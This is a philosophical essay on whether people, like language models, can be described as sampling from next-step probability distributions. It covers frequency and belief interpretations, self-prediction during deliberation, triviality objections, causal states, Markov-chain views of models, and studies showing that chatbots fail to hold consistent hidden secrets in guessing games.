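Some opinions are still better than others. Frank Ramsey argued that the best degree of belief that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome generally equals the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. This standard relies on a frequency, so we again have to choose which group to count. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that treating the probabilities of individual cases as beliefs instead of propensities doesn't solve the problem, because we still have to ask which objective facts should shape the beliefs.

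### What ten acts can settle

Perhaps we could avoid these disputes by watching Nadia for longer and using the record to determine P. Suppose we note whether she phones her mother on ten Sundays in a row and get yes, no, no, yes, yes, yes, no, yes, no, yes.

One model assigns probability 1/2 to a call each week, whatever happened before, so it gives this ten-week record a probability of (1/2)^10, or 1/1024. Another model is a script that assigns probability 1 to "yes" on the first Sunday, "no" on the second, and so on, so it gives the record a probability of 1. Both are legitimate next-step distributions, and a sampler can run either. A third model sets the probability of a call at 0.6 every week, since she phoned on six of the ten Sundays.

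| model | probability of the ten recorded Sundays | probability of a call on the eleventh |
|---|---|---|
| always 0.5 | 1/1024 | 0.5 |
| always 0.6 | about 1/837 | 0.6 |
| script that continues with "yes" | 1 | 1 |
| script that continues with "no" | 1 | 0 |

The scripts fit best only because we wrote them after seeing the record. We could have written a script for any of the 1,024 possible records of ten Sundays. If we write all 1,024 scripts in advance and choose one at random, every record has a probability of 1/1024, as it does under the fair-coin model. This is noise outsourcing again, with the only random choice made before the first Sunday. Someone who began with equal confidence in the coin and in this collection of scripts should still have equal confidence in them after ten Sundays. The same is true for longer records with longer scripts.

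The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar case against the simplest frequency view. If we count a thousand coin tosses as one trial of a thousand-toss experiment, that view implies that the experiment was certain to produce the exact sequence it did, which we don't want to conclude.

We can distinguish between particular models by observing more acts. The eleventh Sunday will refute one of the two scripts in the table, but it can't refute the coin, which allows any record. If 0.6 is the right probability and her habits stay the same, it typically takes about 230 Sundays, or more than four years, for the record to become 100 times more probable under 0.6 than under 0.5. However long we watch, someone can still write a new script that fits everything so far.

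So the record alone never determines P. We also need an assumption that connects one occasion with another, such as that her habits are stable or that she resembles other people. Such assumptions are often reasonable for weekly phone calls, but they are much harder to justify for the job in Bergen, where we have no earlier occasions of the same kind.

### Explicit and attributed distributions

There is no such uncertainty about a language model's next-step distribution. The software holds the distribution in memory as a list of numbers before it picks a token, and an engineer can print the list. If "delayed" has a probability of 0.3, she can also give the program the same history a thousand times and check that it picks "delayed" about 300 times. The list exists during a run even if the program runs only once and is then deleted. So "the model samples from P" literally describes what the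 program does, which is to compute the list and then use it to pick a token.

Some questions of interpretation remain. If the sampling routine uses a pseudorandom generator, the generator's starting value already fixes which token comes next. The physical tendency to produce "delayed" on that run is then 1 or 0, so the 0.3 isn't a single-case propensity. The program still computes the 0.3 and uses it to choose the token, and it matches how often "delayed" is chosen over many starting values.

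Nobody has found such a list in a person. Some neuroscientists suspect that brains draw samples of some kind, but the equivalence provides no evidence for this. This gives critics of the retort a good objection. They say that when Nadia is about to speak, she considers a few things to say and how her listener will take them, rather than every word in the dictionary. A friend who has no idea what she will say might spread probability over thousands of words, but that spread reflects the friend's ignorance. The language model contains its distribution, whereas the distribution for a person is only an observer's model.

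The objection is right that computing a distribution is importantly different from having one attributed by somebody else. Because of this difference, the equivalence doesn't show that people contain a list of next-word probabilities. But the objection doesn't refute the equivalence itself, which leaves open how the process works, just as an orbit can obey an exact equation although the planet computes nothing.

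Astronomers, however, can check an equation against a planet's position night after night, whereas there may be no correct probability for Nadia's answer to the job offer. That would be a more serious problem for the argument, because premise 2 is that every possible sequence has a definite probability. A defender might reply that the past either settles Nadia's answer, so that its probability is 1 or 0, or leaves it to chance, so that the chance has some value. Either way, premise 2 would hold. But some people believe that free choices are neither settled by the past nor governed by chances of any definite size, and the defender has assumed without argument that they are wrong.

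Those people, and anyone else who doubts that Nadia's decision has an objective probability, can still accept the equivalence as a statement about beliefs. If her brother has consistent degrees of belief about everything she might do over the next year, the chain rule turns them into next-step probabilities, and a sampler can draw from these. The theorem can't show that a distribution exists independently of his beliefs.

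### Can Nadia predict herself?

On the belief reading, P can belong to any observer. Several philosophers, however, think Nadia can't have rational probabilities for her own options while she is choosing between them, even though she might seem the best-informed observer. Isaac Levi summed up this view by saying that deliberation crowds out prediction. On this view, her brother can still assign probabilities to her answer all week, and she can do so herself before she starts deliberating and after she has decided.

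Wolfgang Spohn (1977) argued that a model of a decision shouldn't include such probabilities. To choose well, Nadia needs to know what is likely to happen if she goes, what is likely to happen if she stays, and how much she would like each result. She then picks the option she likes best, however likely she was to pick it, so we couldn't discover a probability for the act from her preferences or her choice.

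His second argument concerns betting. Suppose a cup of tea is worth £3 to Nadia this morning and a cup of coffee is worth £2. Someone offers her a bet that costs £1 and pays £4 if she drinks coffee. If she takes the bet and drinks coffee, she gets £2 of enjoyment and a £3 profit, which is worth more to her than the tea. If the bet cost £9 and paid £12, her profit would still be £3, so it would be just as attractive to her. But for her brother, the first bet is worth buying only if he thinks the probability that she will drink coffee is above 1/4, and the second only if he thinks it is above 3/4.

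A bet that costs 10p and pays 60p offers far better odds than either, but she should refuse it because a profit of 50p wouldn't make up for losing the tea. Only the profit matters to her because she controls whether she wins. So if degrees of belief are the odds at which a person is willing to bet, she has none for her own act. Levi reached a related conclusion by a different argument. He argued that if an agent strictly prefers one option, her fair betting rate becomes 1 for that option and 0 for the other.

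In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek accepts the point about odds but objects to identifying beliefs with bets. He is almost certain that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying about it, and his confidence would drop. The bet interferes with the event, so it measures his earlier confidence badly. Betting on one's own choice interferes in the same way. He adds that deliberation plays no part in the betting argument, which would apply equally to things Nadia will do next month but hasn't begun to think about. Levi's thesis allows probabilities for those. Wlodek Rabinowicz (2002), whose analysis of the bets Hájek draws on, also concluded that deliberation need not crowd out self-prediction. Hájek's reply seems sufficient to answer the betting argument, but it leaves us without an easy way to measure the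 probabilities it allows Nadia to have.

Levi had another argument that doesn't depend on bets alone. Suppose Nadia is rational and assigns probabilities to her options. According to Levi, she must then be certain that she will choose rationally, and so certain that she won't choose an irrational option. But she can't seriously deliberate about an option she is certain not to choose. The options open to her are then just the rational ones, and the principles of rational choice have nothing left to exclude. Since those principles do sometimes exclude options, Levi infers that she can't assign probabilities to her options.

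Hájek denies several of these steps. A rational person can doubt her own rationality. Even if Nadia is certain that she will choose rationally, she may not yet know which choice is rational, and she deliberates to find out. If she were so perfectly rational that she saw the answer at once, she wouldn't need to deliberate. And she can be certain that she won't drink a shot of petrol while still being able to drink one. The second reply seems the strongest, because it describes ordinary deliberation.

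Huw Price has argued that, from her own point of view, an agent has no evidence about how she will choose. The philosopher James M. Joyce (2002) took almost the opposite view, which Hájek adopts. As Nadia makes up her mind, her own will provides evidence about what she will do. This evidence overrides whatever her brother could infer from her past, so she has better grounds for a prediction than he does. Hájek also asks us to imagine someone choosing between job offers from two universities when one dean adds $10,000 to the salary. She would naturally think she is now more likely to take that job, even though she hasn't finished deciding.

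Spohn's claim that these probabilities have no role in decisions also faces counterexamples. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the value of an act depends on how probable each state of the world is given the act. The usual definition of this conditional probability divides by the probability of the act, so the act needs a probability. In Brian Skyrms's theory, deliberation consists in revising the probabilities of one's options. Suppose Nadia values accepting the job at 1 and declining it at 0, and begins with equal probabilities, so the average value is 1/2. A simple rule adds to each option's probability the amount, if any, by which its value exceeds the average, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Repeating this raises the probability of accepting from 1/2 to 2/3, then to 3/4, 4/5 and so on towards 1.

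Some of the disagreement may be about words. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) argues that the thesis holds if we define degrees of belief by what people do, as Ramsey did, but fails under a trivial extension of his model. It also argues that Joyce rejects the thesis only because of how he uses terms such as "intention", "prediction" and "belief". In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Katia Vavova objects that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis and the best argument for it. She thinks a real puzzle remains about what to do with evidence of how one is likely to act. A smoker deciding whether to quit may know that nine out of ten people like him start again. He would be foolish to ignore this, but if he treats it as settling what he will do, he is no longer deciding.

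If Spohn and Levi are right, everyone except Nadia can use "Nadia samples from P" as a statement of belief while she is making up her mind. The equivalence still holds because it can use her brother's probabilities. If Hájek is right, she can have probabilities of her own, but it doesn't follow that she draws her answer from them. In the example based on Skyrms's theory, her probability passes through 2/3 and 3/4 on the way to a decision, but she never uses a random number to choose with those odds. The software that runs a language model does choose that way from its list. Frank Arntzenius's version of the theory comes closer to sampling, because deliberation can end with probabilities well short of 1.

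She also cannot use her brother's description to decide. If she heard his 0.7 and let a random number choose for her with those odds, she would make his number correct only by giving up the deliberation he was trying to predict.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes that freedom limits what other people can predict too, so that we can't always predict what a free agent will do, even if we have full information about her and her situation and she doesn't decide at random. This might happen if the agent is contrary. Suppose Nadia will decline if her brother tells her the probability that she'll accept is at least 1/2, and accept if he gives a lower number. Any number he announces will be wrong. But a next-step distribution still exists if the history includes his announcement. After hearing "0.7", she declines with probability 1, and he could correctly write that in a sealed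 envelope as long as he didn't tell her.

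## Does a description that fits everything say anything?

If someone tells Nadia's brother that her mornings can be described by next-step probabilities, he can't rule out any behaviour. She might drink coffee every day, never drink it, or decide based on the number of pigeons on the roof, and some set of next-step probabilities would match her in each case. The triviality objection to the equivalence is that if a description fits every possible behaviour, we learn nothing about a thing from hearing that the description fits it.

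Shannon's measure of information leads to the same conclusion. A message that had a probability of 1/8 carries three bits, and a message that was certain carries none. Anyone who accepts that Nadia's behaviour has definite probabilities can already be certain that it has next-step probabilities, so being told this gives them no information.

The objection applies only to the claim that some distribution or other fits her. If her brother hears that she walks to work on two-thirds of the mornings when she has coffee, he has learned something, and watching her for a few months could show that it was wrong. Likewise, we learn very little from hearing that a language model has a next-token distribution, but we could learn a great deal about what it will write by looking at the probabilities.

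Philosophers and computer scientists have previously encountered descriptions that seem to fit everything. Two of these cases help show what the objection does and doesn't undermine.

### Can a rock run any program?

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain simple kind. He was arguing against the theory that having a mind is just a matter of running the right program. If a rock runs every program, that theory implies that rocks have minds. David Chalmers reconstructs and replies to the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

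Putnam's programs are finite-state automata, which consist of a list of states and a rule for which state comes next. His example alternates between two states, A and B. Suppose we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Putnam assumes that its exact physical condition never repeats, because radiation from its surroundings keeps altering it. We can therefore give a separate name to the range of conditions it passes through in each minute, from s₁ to s₇. If we count s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ as A, and s₂, s₄ and s₆ as B, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the program requires. The method works for any other program of this kind, because we can count the rock's condition during each minute as whichever state the program should be in.

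This is much like the scripts for Nadia's Sunday phone calls, which fitted perfectly because we wrote them after seeing the record. The rock contributes only the fact that it changes from one minute to the next.

Chalmers objects that running a program takes more than going through the right sequence once. If the program's rule is that B follows A, then the rock must go into b however it came to be in a. If a lorry had shaken the ground at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a condition that we hadn't assigned to either state. Most programs also have rules for states that they don't reach on a particular run, and nothing in Putnam's rock corresponds to those. Chalmers says that a videotape of someone's life might also go through the right sequence without being a cognitive system.

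He then finds that an object can meet both demands quite easily. If it has a reliable clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it, it runs every program that takes no input. He concludes that such programs are too simple to describe a mind. Adding inputs does not fully solve this problem. One program might always output zero, while another checks whether its input is a prime number and then outputs zero anyway. By the definition so far, a machine built to run the first program also runs the second, provided that it has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs.

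Chalmers's solution is to describe programs whose states have many parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the object and must change in the right way for every combination of the other parts. An object could fake a three-part program only by tripling in size at every step, so after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger. Chalmers admits that his definition still allows these impossibly large fakes and probably needs a further condition. But it excludes rocks and the wall that John Searle said in 1990 could be seen as running the WordStar word processor.

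In a rejoinder, *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), Mark Bishop defends a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argues that over a finite period, every open physical system implements the trace of a program's run, the sequence of states the program actually goes through. This claim is closer to the equivalence, which also concerns the sequences a process produces.

The equivalence remains uninformative even if we follow Chalmers and ask what Nadia would do in situations that never arise. A policy covers those situations, but anything with definite tendencies has some policy, including a set of traffic lights. Chalmers avoids this problem by starting with a particular complex program and asking whether the object matches it. The claim that a rock runs some program or other is still true but uninformative, since, as he points out, every system runs a program with only one state.

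### Does everything maximise something?

People often describe an agent as maximising a utility function, which measures how good each outcome is from the agent's point of view. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg use a very general utility function that assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every history of observations and actions. The agent tries to maximise the sum of these numbers over time, with later numbers counting for less.

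This definition doesn't restrict what the function can reward. We can write one for Nadia that gives 1 whenever her latest action is the one she actually takes after that history, and 0 otherwise. She then gets 1 at every step. If each step counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, her total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. No function of this kind can give more than 1 per step, so no other policy could do better. Traffic lights maximise utility in the same way if we give them 1 for showing green after red-and-amber, and so would a person who made the same mistake every morning, if we gave them 1 for making it.

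Random behaviour needs one extra step. Suppose Nadia walks after two out of every three coffees and takes the bus after the third. If the reward function gives her 1 for either choice, everything she does is optimal, but so is always taking the bus, so the function doesn't account for her walking two thirds of the time. Noise outsourcing solves this by including the random number in the history. Her choice is then a fixed function of the history, and we can give a reward of 1 for that choice alone.

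So "Nadia maximises some utility function" is empty too, because we had to know her whole policy before we could write the function, and we can't use it to predict anything we didn't put into it. But knowing that she wants to be at her desk by nine would let us work out what she would probably do if the bus were cancelled, even if it never had been before. Orseau and colleagues give the example of a neural network from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and lets us predict a good deal.

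### What the emptiness does to the argument

Someone who says that a language model can't be thinking, because it only produces tokens from a next-step distribution, is relying on a general rule that nothing which fits this description thinks. The reply is as follows:

1. People fit the input–output description.
2. People think.
3. Therefore, fitting the description does not rule out thinking.

This argument is valid, because one counterexample is enough to refute a general rule. Its first premise is trivial, but that doesn't matter. The critic's argument works only if the description separates language models from thinkers, and a description that fits everything can't do that.

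Some people go further and argue like this:

1. People fit the input–output description, and people think.
2. Language models fit the description.
3. Therefore, language models think.

This argument is invalid. Traffic lights also fit the description, so the same reasoning would show that traffic lights think.

An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that we would be more likely to make it if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. A language model has next-step probabilities whether or not it thinks, so learning that it fits this description should not change your estimate of the chance that it thinks, whether you started at 10 per cent or 90 per cent. Saying that a language model "just predicts the next token" therefore doesn't count as evidence for or against the claim that it thinks.

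The critic might answer that "just" was the important word, because it makes the phrase a claim about mechanism. That claim could well be true of some systems, but the fact that a system has next-step probabilities is no evidence for it.

The critic could also fall back on a narrower description, that the system computes an explicit list of probabilities. Nobody has found such a list in a person, so this description isn't trivial, and the reply "so do you" no longer works because it may be false. But the critic now has to explain why a system that ends each step by computing such a list couldn't have been thinking beforehand. The list is the last stage of a long calculation and doesn't show what the earlier stages are like.

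### How restrictions restore content

A description is informative when some possible behaviour would not fit it. An unrestricted distribution assigns a probability to each of the 1,024 possible records of Nadia's ten Sundays. We can adjust 1,023 of these probabilities freely (the last has to bring the total to 1), so we can fit any behaviour.

Now suppose that only the previous Sunday affects whether Nadia calls, and that the rule is the same every week. This leaves three numbers: the probability of a call on the first Sunday, after a week with a call, and after a week without one. These assumptions rule out a great deal. For example, Nadia can't be phoning on exactly every third Sunday, because she would have to call after the second silent Sunday but not after the first, and the rule gives the same probability of a call after both.

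Both restrictions are necessary. If the rule could change from week to week, we could set it to "call" on the first, fourth and seventh Sundays, and we would be writing a script again. We also have to fix the three numbers before we test them. If we estimate them from one year of calls, the next year's calls can show that we were wrong.

A restriction is useful only if the extra simplicity is worth the loss of fit. We can compare the two by adding the bits needed to write down the description to the bits needed to record what Nadia did, given the description. The second number is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the description assigned to the record. Suppose she calls on six Sundays out of ten, or on 600 out of 1,000, and we choose a fixed probability from the nine values 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. Specifying our choice takes about 3.2 bits.

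| description | total bits, 10 Sundays | total bits, 1,000 Sundays |
|---|---|---|
| fair coin every week | 10 | 1,000 |
| probability 0.6 every week | 3.2 + 9.7 = 12.9 | 3.2 + 971 = about 974 |
| script of every call | 10 + 0 = 10 | 1,000 + 0 = 1,000 |

The script takes one bit per Sunday to write, so it never does better than the coin. After ten Sundays, using the value 0.6 saves less than the 3.2 bits needed to state it. After 1,000, it saves about 26 bits overall, because stating the value takes the same 3.2 bits however long the record is. If Nadia called every other Sunday, the instruction "alternate" would take only a few bits and would describe all 1,000 Sundays.

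### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues use this kind of comparison to make it informative to say that a system pursues a goal. They accept that we can describe every system both as an agent, which acts to maximise a utility function, and as a device (what we have been calling a policy), which responds to its inputs by a rule. They ask which description better accounts for what the system did.

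In theory, they give a description of ℓ bits a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, so each additional bit halves the weight. They then multiply the weight by the probability of the observed behaviour under that description. Their experiments are simpler. A triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which are the possible goals. The possible devices choose each move based on the square in front of the triangle and its previous move, and there are about 10¹⁴ such rules even without randomness. The researchers measured how improbable each path was under a mixture of all the agents and under a mixture of all the devices. In the table, lower numbers are better, and a number lower by 1 means that the path was about 2.7 times more probable.

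| path of the triangle | as a device | as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The device description wins easily for the circles. The agent description wins for the direct route and also for the clumsy one, because the balloon was hard to reach and few simple reactions would have taken the triangle there. For the random path, the method gives a probability of 92 per cent that the triangle is a device. This is misleading, because neither description captures any pattern in the path. Giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 produces a score of about 138.6, which is better than the score for either description.

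The results also depend on which descriptions the researchers allowed. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for a different one. Describing it as an agent that could never change its goal scored 92.1, worse than the 64.5 for describing it as a device. When the researchers allowed occasional changes of goal, the agent score improved to 30.3.

A utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the triangle does wasn't an option here, since only four goals were available. The general theory allows it, but it has to contain a copy of the triangle's policy, so we would expect it to be about as long as the device description. Orseau and colleagues note that it could still cause trouble in a version of the theory that also penalises long computations. An agent's planning is exempt from that penalty, so everything might look like an agent. They suggest compensating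 by doubling the penalty on a goal's length, so that a goal of ℓ bits has a weight of 2^−2ℓ. This is a reasonable fix, but it shows that the answer depends partly on how we set the penalties. They accept this and describe the result as a subjective probability.

### How much of the past matters

Another measure of how much a process's next-step probabilities contain doesn't require us to choose a language for writing descriptions. In *Computational Mechanics* (1999), Shalizi and Crutchfield ask how much of the past we need to remember to predict the future as well as possible. They put two histories in the same group, called a causal state, if both give the same probabilities to everything that could follow, however far ahead we look. We can forget the difference between two histories in the same causal state without predicting any worse.

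Suppose Nadia never phones her mother two Sundays running. If she didn't call last Sunday, she tosses a fair coin to decide whether to call. Only last Sunday matters for predicting whether she'll call, so the process has two causal states, "called last week" and "didn't call last week". In the long run she calls on a third of Sundays, so the process is in the first state a third of the time.

The statistical complexity of a process is the average number of bits needed to say which causal state it is in. For Nadia it is 1/3 × log₂ 3 + 2/3 × log₂ 1.5, or about 0.92 bits. For the simplified traffic signal that repeats red, amber, green, amber, it is 2 bits, because the two ambers belong to different causal states and all four states are equally common. A fair coin is completely unpredictable but has no structure to describe. Its statistical complexity is 0, because every history of tosses gives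 the same probabilities for future tosses, so it has only one causal state.

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the causal states predict as well as the whole history does. They also prove that any other grouping of histories that predicts equally well has at least as high a statistical complexity, and that no essentially different grouping achieves the minimum. If a group mixed histories from two causal states, it would combine histories with different futures, and predictions would get worse. A rival grouping that predicts as well can therefore only subdivide the causal states, which adds distinctions that don't improve prediction. The proof assumes that time comes in steps and that the statistics of the process don't change over time. The second assumption is often false of people because their habits change.

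In the equivalence, every history can have its own next-step distribution. If we say instead that Nadia's phone calls have two causal states, we claim that all her possible histories fall into two groups, and a long enough record could show we were wrong. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* calls statistical complexity an objective property of the system. That seems right once we have decided what to record, but if we also recorded the length of each call, the number of causal states might change.

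The word "causal" can also mislead. Shalizi and Crutchfield use it in its weakest sense, to mean that one kind of event regularly follows another. A causal state is a set of histories, and there may be no part of Nadia's brain that corresponds to it. Causal states can be hard to find, and *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) calls the lack of a general-purpose method for finding them the main drawback of the approach.

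### A Markov chain with 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ states

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues show in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) that every language model that reads a limited amount of text is a Markov chain. In this chain, a state is the entire text that the model can currently read. When the model adds a token, the chain moves to the state for the longer text, and once the text has reached the maximum length, the oldest token drops out. The best-known Markov chains of language, Markov's vowels and consonants and Shannon's strings of near-English, had very small states, such as one letter or one word, so the comparison with them makes the result sound more damaging than it is.

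A language model can correctly be called a Markov chain, but the label excludes very little. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and can read 1,000 tokens at a time. It then has 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, possible full-length states. The next step in a Markov chain may depend only on the present state, but here that state includes all 1,000 tokens, and the next token can depend on them in any way. The label does rule out any influence from text the model can no longer read, except through that text's effect on the tokens still in view. It doesn't describe how the model uses the text it can read. Two passages that differ only in an early comma count as different states, even if they lead to practically the same future and so would almost share a causal state.

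For a very small model, the chain can be informative. Zekri and colleagues trained one on a sequence of forty 0s and 1s, in which each digit depended on whether the sum of the previous three was even. The model could read at most three digits at a time, so it had only 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. That was few enough to write out the probability of every transition and see the model's whole behaviour at once.

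They also prove that if a large model runs for long enough, the probability of each state settles at a value that doesn't depend on the prompt. The small model settled in about 300 steps at an ordinary level of randomness and in about 30 at a higher one. The speed the theorem guarantees depends on the smallest probability of getting from one full-length text to another in as many steps as the model can read tokens. Because the probabilities of 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts must add up to 1, the smallest can't be more than about 1 in 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. The guarantee would therefore be uninformative until the model had produced more than 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ tokens, although a real model might settle much sooner.

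Zekri and colleagues get more informative results when they add assumptions about the network inside the model. Counting how often each transition occurs is one way to learn a Markov chain, but it needs more data as the number of states grows. Under their assumptions, the amount of data a language model needs grows only in proportion to the size of its vocabulary. To test a related prediction, they gave Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, sequences from Markov chains and asked it to infer the transition probabilities. It did about as well as counting with three states and better with 700.

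By one estimate, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has about 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions and was trained on about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens of text. Almost none of those transitions can have occurred in the training text, so GPT-3 must generalise in some way to assign probabilities to the rest. We can't tell how it generalises just from knowing that it is a Markov chain, because a model that gave every token the same probability after every text would also be a Markov chain with the same states.

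## Does the equivalence survive limits on memory and computing time?

The proof of the equivalence doesn't limit how much a sampler remembers or how long it takes on each step. Language models and people have limits on both. For a sampler that could actually run, we have to consider processes that keep information outside the record and next-step probabilities that take too long to compute.

### A secret number

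Nadia's brother asks her to think of a number from 1 to 4 and keep it to herself. Suppose she picks each number equally often. He asks whether her number is above 2, then whether it is even, and then tells her to reveal it. There are four possible transcripts, each with probability 1/4: "no, no, 1", "no, yes, 2", "yes, no, 3" and "yes, yes, 4".

A sampler can produce the same transcripts without picking a number first. It answers "yes" to each question with probability 1/2, and at the end it writes the only number that fits both answers. Each transcript again has probability 1/4, so we couldn't tell Nadia from the sampler by reading finished games, however many we read.

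Suppose we could rewind a game to the moment just after the first "yes" and let it continue from there many times. Nadia's number is a hidden state held in her memory, and rewinding restores it, so if she picked 3, she will reveal 3 every time. The sampler has no hidden state, so rewinding restores only the word "yes", and the sampler will reveal 3 in about half of the continuations and 4 in the other half.

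This doesn't refute the equivalence, because a game with two endings is a longer record with its own distribution. When the first answer is "yes", Nadia's two endings are both 3 half the time and both 4 the other half. A sampler could match this too if it saw the first ending while producing the second. But rewinding hides the first ending from both players, and Nadia's endings match only because of something she keeps outside the transcript.

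We could try to make the sampler imitate this by saving its random numbers. Suppose it draws a number u between 0 and 1 before the game, keeps it through every rewind, and says "yes" to the next question if u is below 1/2. It will then give the same answer whenever we repeat the same question. But if we ask "Is it 3?" in one continuation and "Is it 4?" in another, it will say "yes" to both or "no" to both, whereas Nadia will say "yes" to exactly one. We could fix this by making it say "yes" to 3 when u is below 1/2 and "yes" to 4 otherwise, but then u would determine the secret number from the start of the game.

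### Do chatbots hold a secret?

Chatbots that work only from the transcript behave like the sampler. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) discuss twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. They explain that a chatbot makes up answers that fit its earlier ones without settling on an object at the start, so many objects remain possible until late in the game. If the human gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot names one that fits. If the human then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Regenerating the reply is roughly like rewinding Nadia.

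In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. In separate conversations, they then asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, with 200 trials for each number. An honest player with one number in mind would say "yes" to exactly one of the ten questions, so the ten rates of "yes" should add up to 1. For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05, so these models answered "no" almost every time.

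A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 had a total of 1.085, but this was probably luck, because its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when the range was 1 to 20. Even a total of exactly 1 wouldn't show that a model had picked a number, because a sampler with no secret could say "yes" to each question a tenth of the time. For the same reason, a model with no secret need not have a total near 0. Such a total shows that the model imitates an honest player poorly, even in ordinary games without rewinding.

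In their second test, the model was asked to think of an object and answer up to 250 comparison questions, such as whether the object was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in 13.5 per cent of 200 games. The researchers then told it the object with every question and gave it the correct rankings of weights, sizes and so on. This raised its success rate to only 27.5 per cent. Huang and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is keeping an unstated object in memory, but the model still failed most games when it did not have to remember anything.

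In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model play a game in which it was supposed to secretly choose one of ten numbers and then answer another model's questions. After every answer, the researchers asked the model in a separate copy of the conversation which number it had chosen. They set most of the models to always produce the highest-scoring token, so random sampling couldn't explain a change in those models' replies. GPT-4o still changed its reply on 43 per cent of turns, and at least once in every game. Luo and colleagues describe this as drift in an internal goal.

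Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that there was no earlier choice to drift away from. He showed two open models ten options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run therefore contained identical text up to that point. Since the text fixes the internal state of such a model, that state was also identical in every run and could not have contained a choice that differed between runs. When he then asked for the choice, the answers were spread over the ten options. When the text included the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", the models gave that option a probability of about 99.9 per cent, and their replies to later probes hardly ever changed.

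Shkolnikov is an independent researcher and the paper is a preprint, but his main point doesn't depend much on the measurements, because it follows from how the programs work. The spread of answers is evidence against the possibility that a model had the same number in every run. The word "memory" is also slightly misleading here, because his results show that the models remembered a number very well once there was one.

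### Private notes

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove that a program that sees only the conversation can't both keep a word secret and answer guesses about it consistently. In Hangman, one player chooses a word and the other guesses its letters. Suppose the conversation fits both "jazz" and "fuzz", and the next guess is J. The right answer is "yes" for "jazz" and "no" for "fuzz", but the program has the same probability of answering "yes" whichever word it is supposed to have chosen, so it can't be right in both cases. It could avoid this by revealing the word, but that ruins the game. The theorem applies only if the word varies from game to game, because a program that always used "jazz" could play consistently without memory.

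To test whether the model had a fixed secret, Baldelli and colleagues split each conversation after four turns. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its secret. In other branches they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate, using five candidates that fitted the conversation so far. The model passed if it said "yes" to the secret it had revealed and "no" to the rest. They also ran a more practical game, in which the model plays a patient with an undisclosed illness so that a medical student can practise diagnosis. The table compares models that saw only the conversation with models that could also keep a private note and rewrite it on each turn. Each percentage is based on 50 games.

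| model | Hangman, conversation only | Hangman, private note | diagnosis, conversation only | diagnosis, private note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 76% | 2% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 98% | 26% | 96% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 92% | 12% | 18% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 100% | 14% | 56% |

The note made a large difference in every case except Qwen3 32B as a patient, which had a strong tendency to reveal the illness in that game. Software that searches the earlier conversation for relevant facts was mostly no better than the conversation alone, which makes sense because the secret was never in the conversation.

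These results concern choices that the text leaves open. A model can still favour a particular answer before writing it. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) repeatedly measured how strongly Qwen3 favoured "yes" over "no" while it was writing the text that led up to its answer. In all the main conditions, the preference settled before the answer appeared, and it usually matched the model's eventual answer, whether or not that answer was correct. This is compatible with Shkolnikov's argument, because the text already written can determine a preference, though not which of ten equally suitable numbers a player has picked at random.

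### Two primes and their product

In the number game, Nadia has to remember only one thing. The sampler has to remember every answer so far and find a number that fits them all. This is easy with four numbers, but for other secrets it can be extremely hard.

Suppose Nadia picks two prime numbers, 89 and 97, multiplies them, and writes "The prime factors of 8633 are 89 × 97". She has done one multiplication. A sampler that has only the text up to the word "are" must find the primes from their product. The obvious method, dividing 8633 by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, succeeds on the twenty-fourth prime. If each prime had 300 digits, Nadia could still pick two and multiply them quickly with a computer, but nobody has published a method that would let an ordinary computer recover them in a reasonable time.

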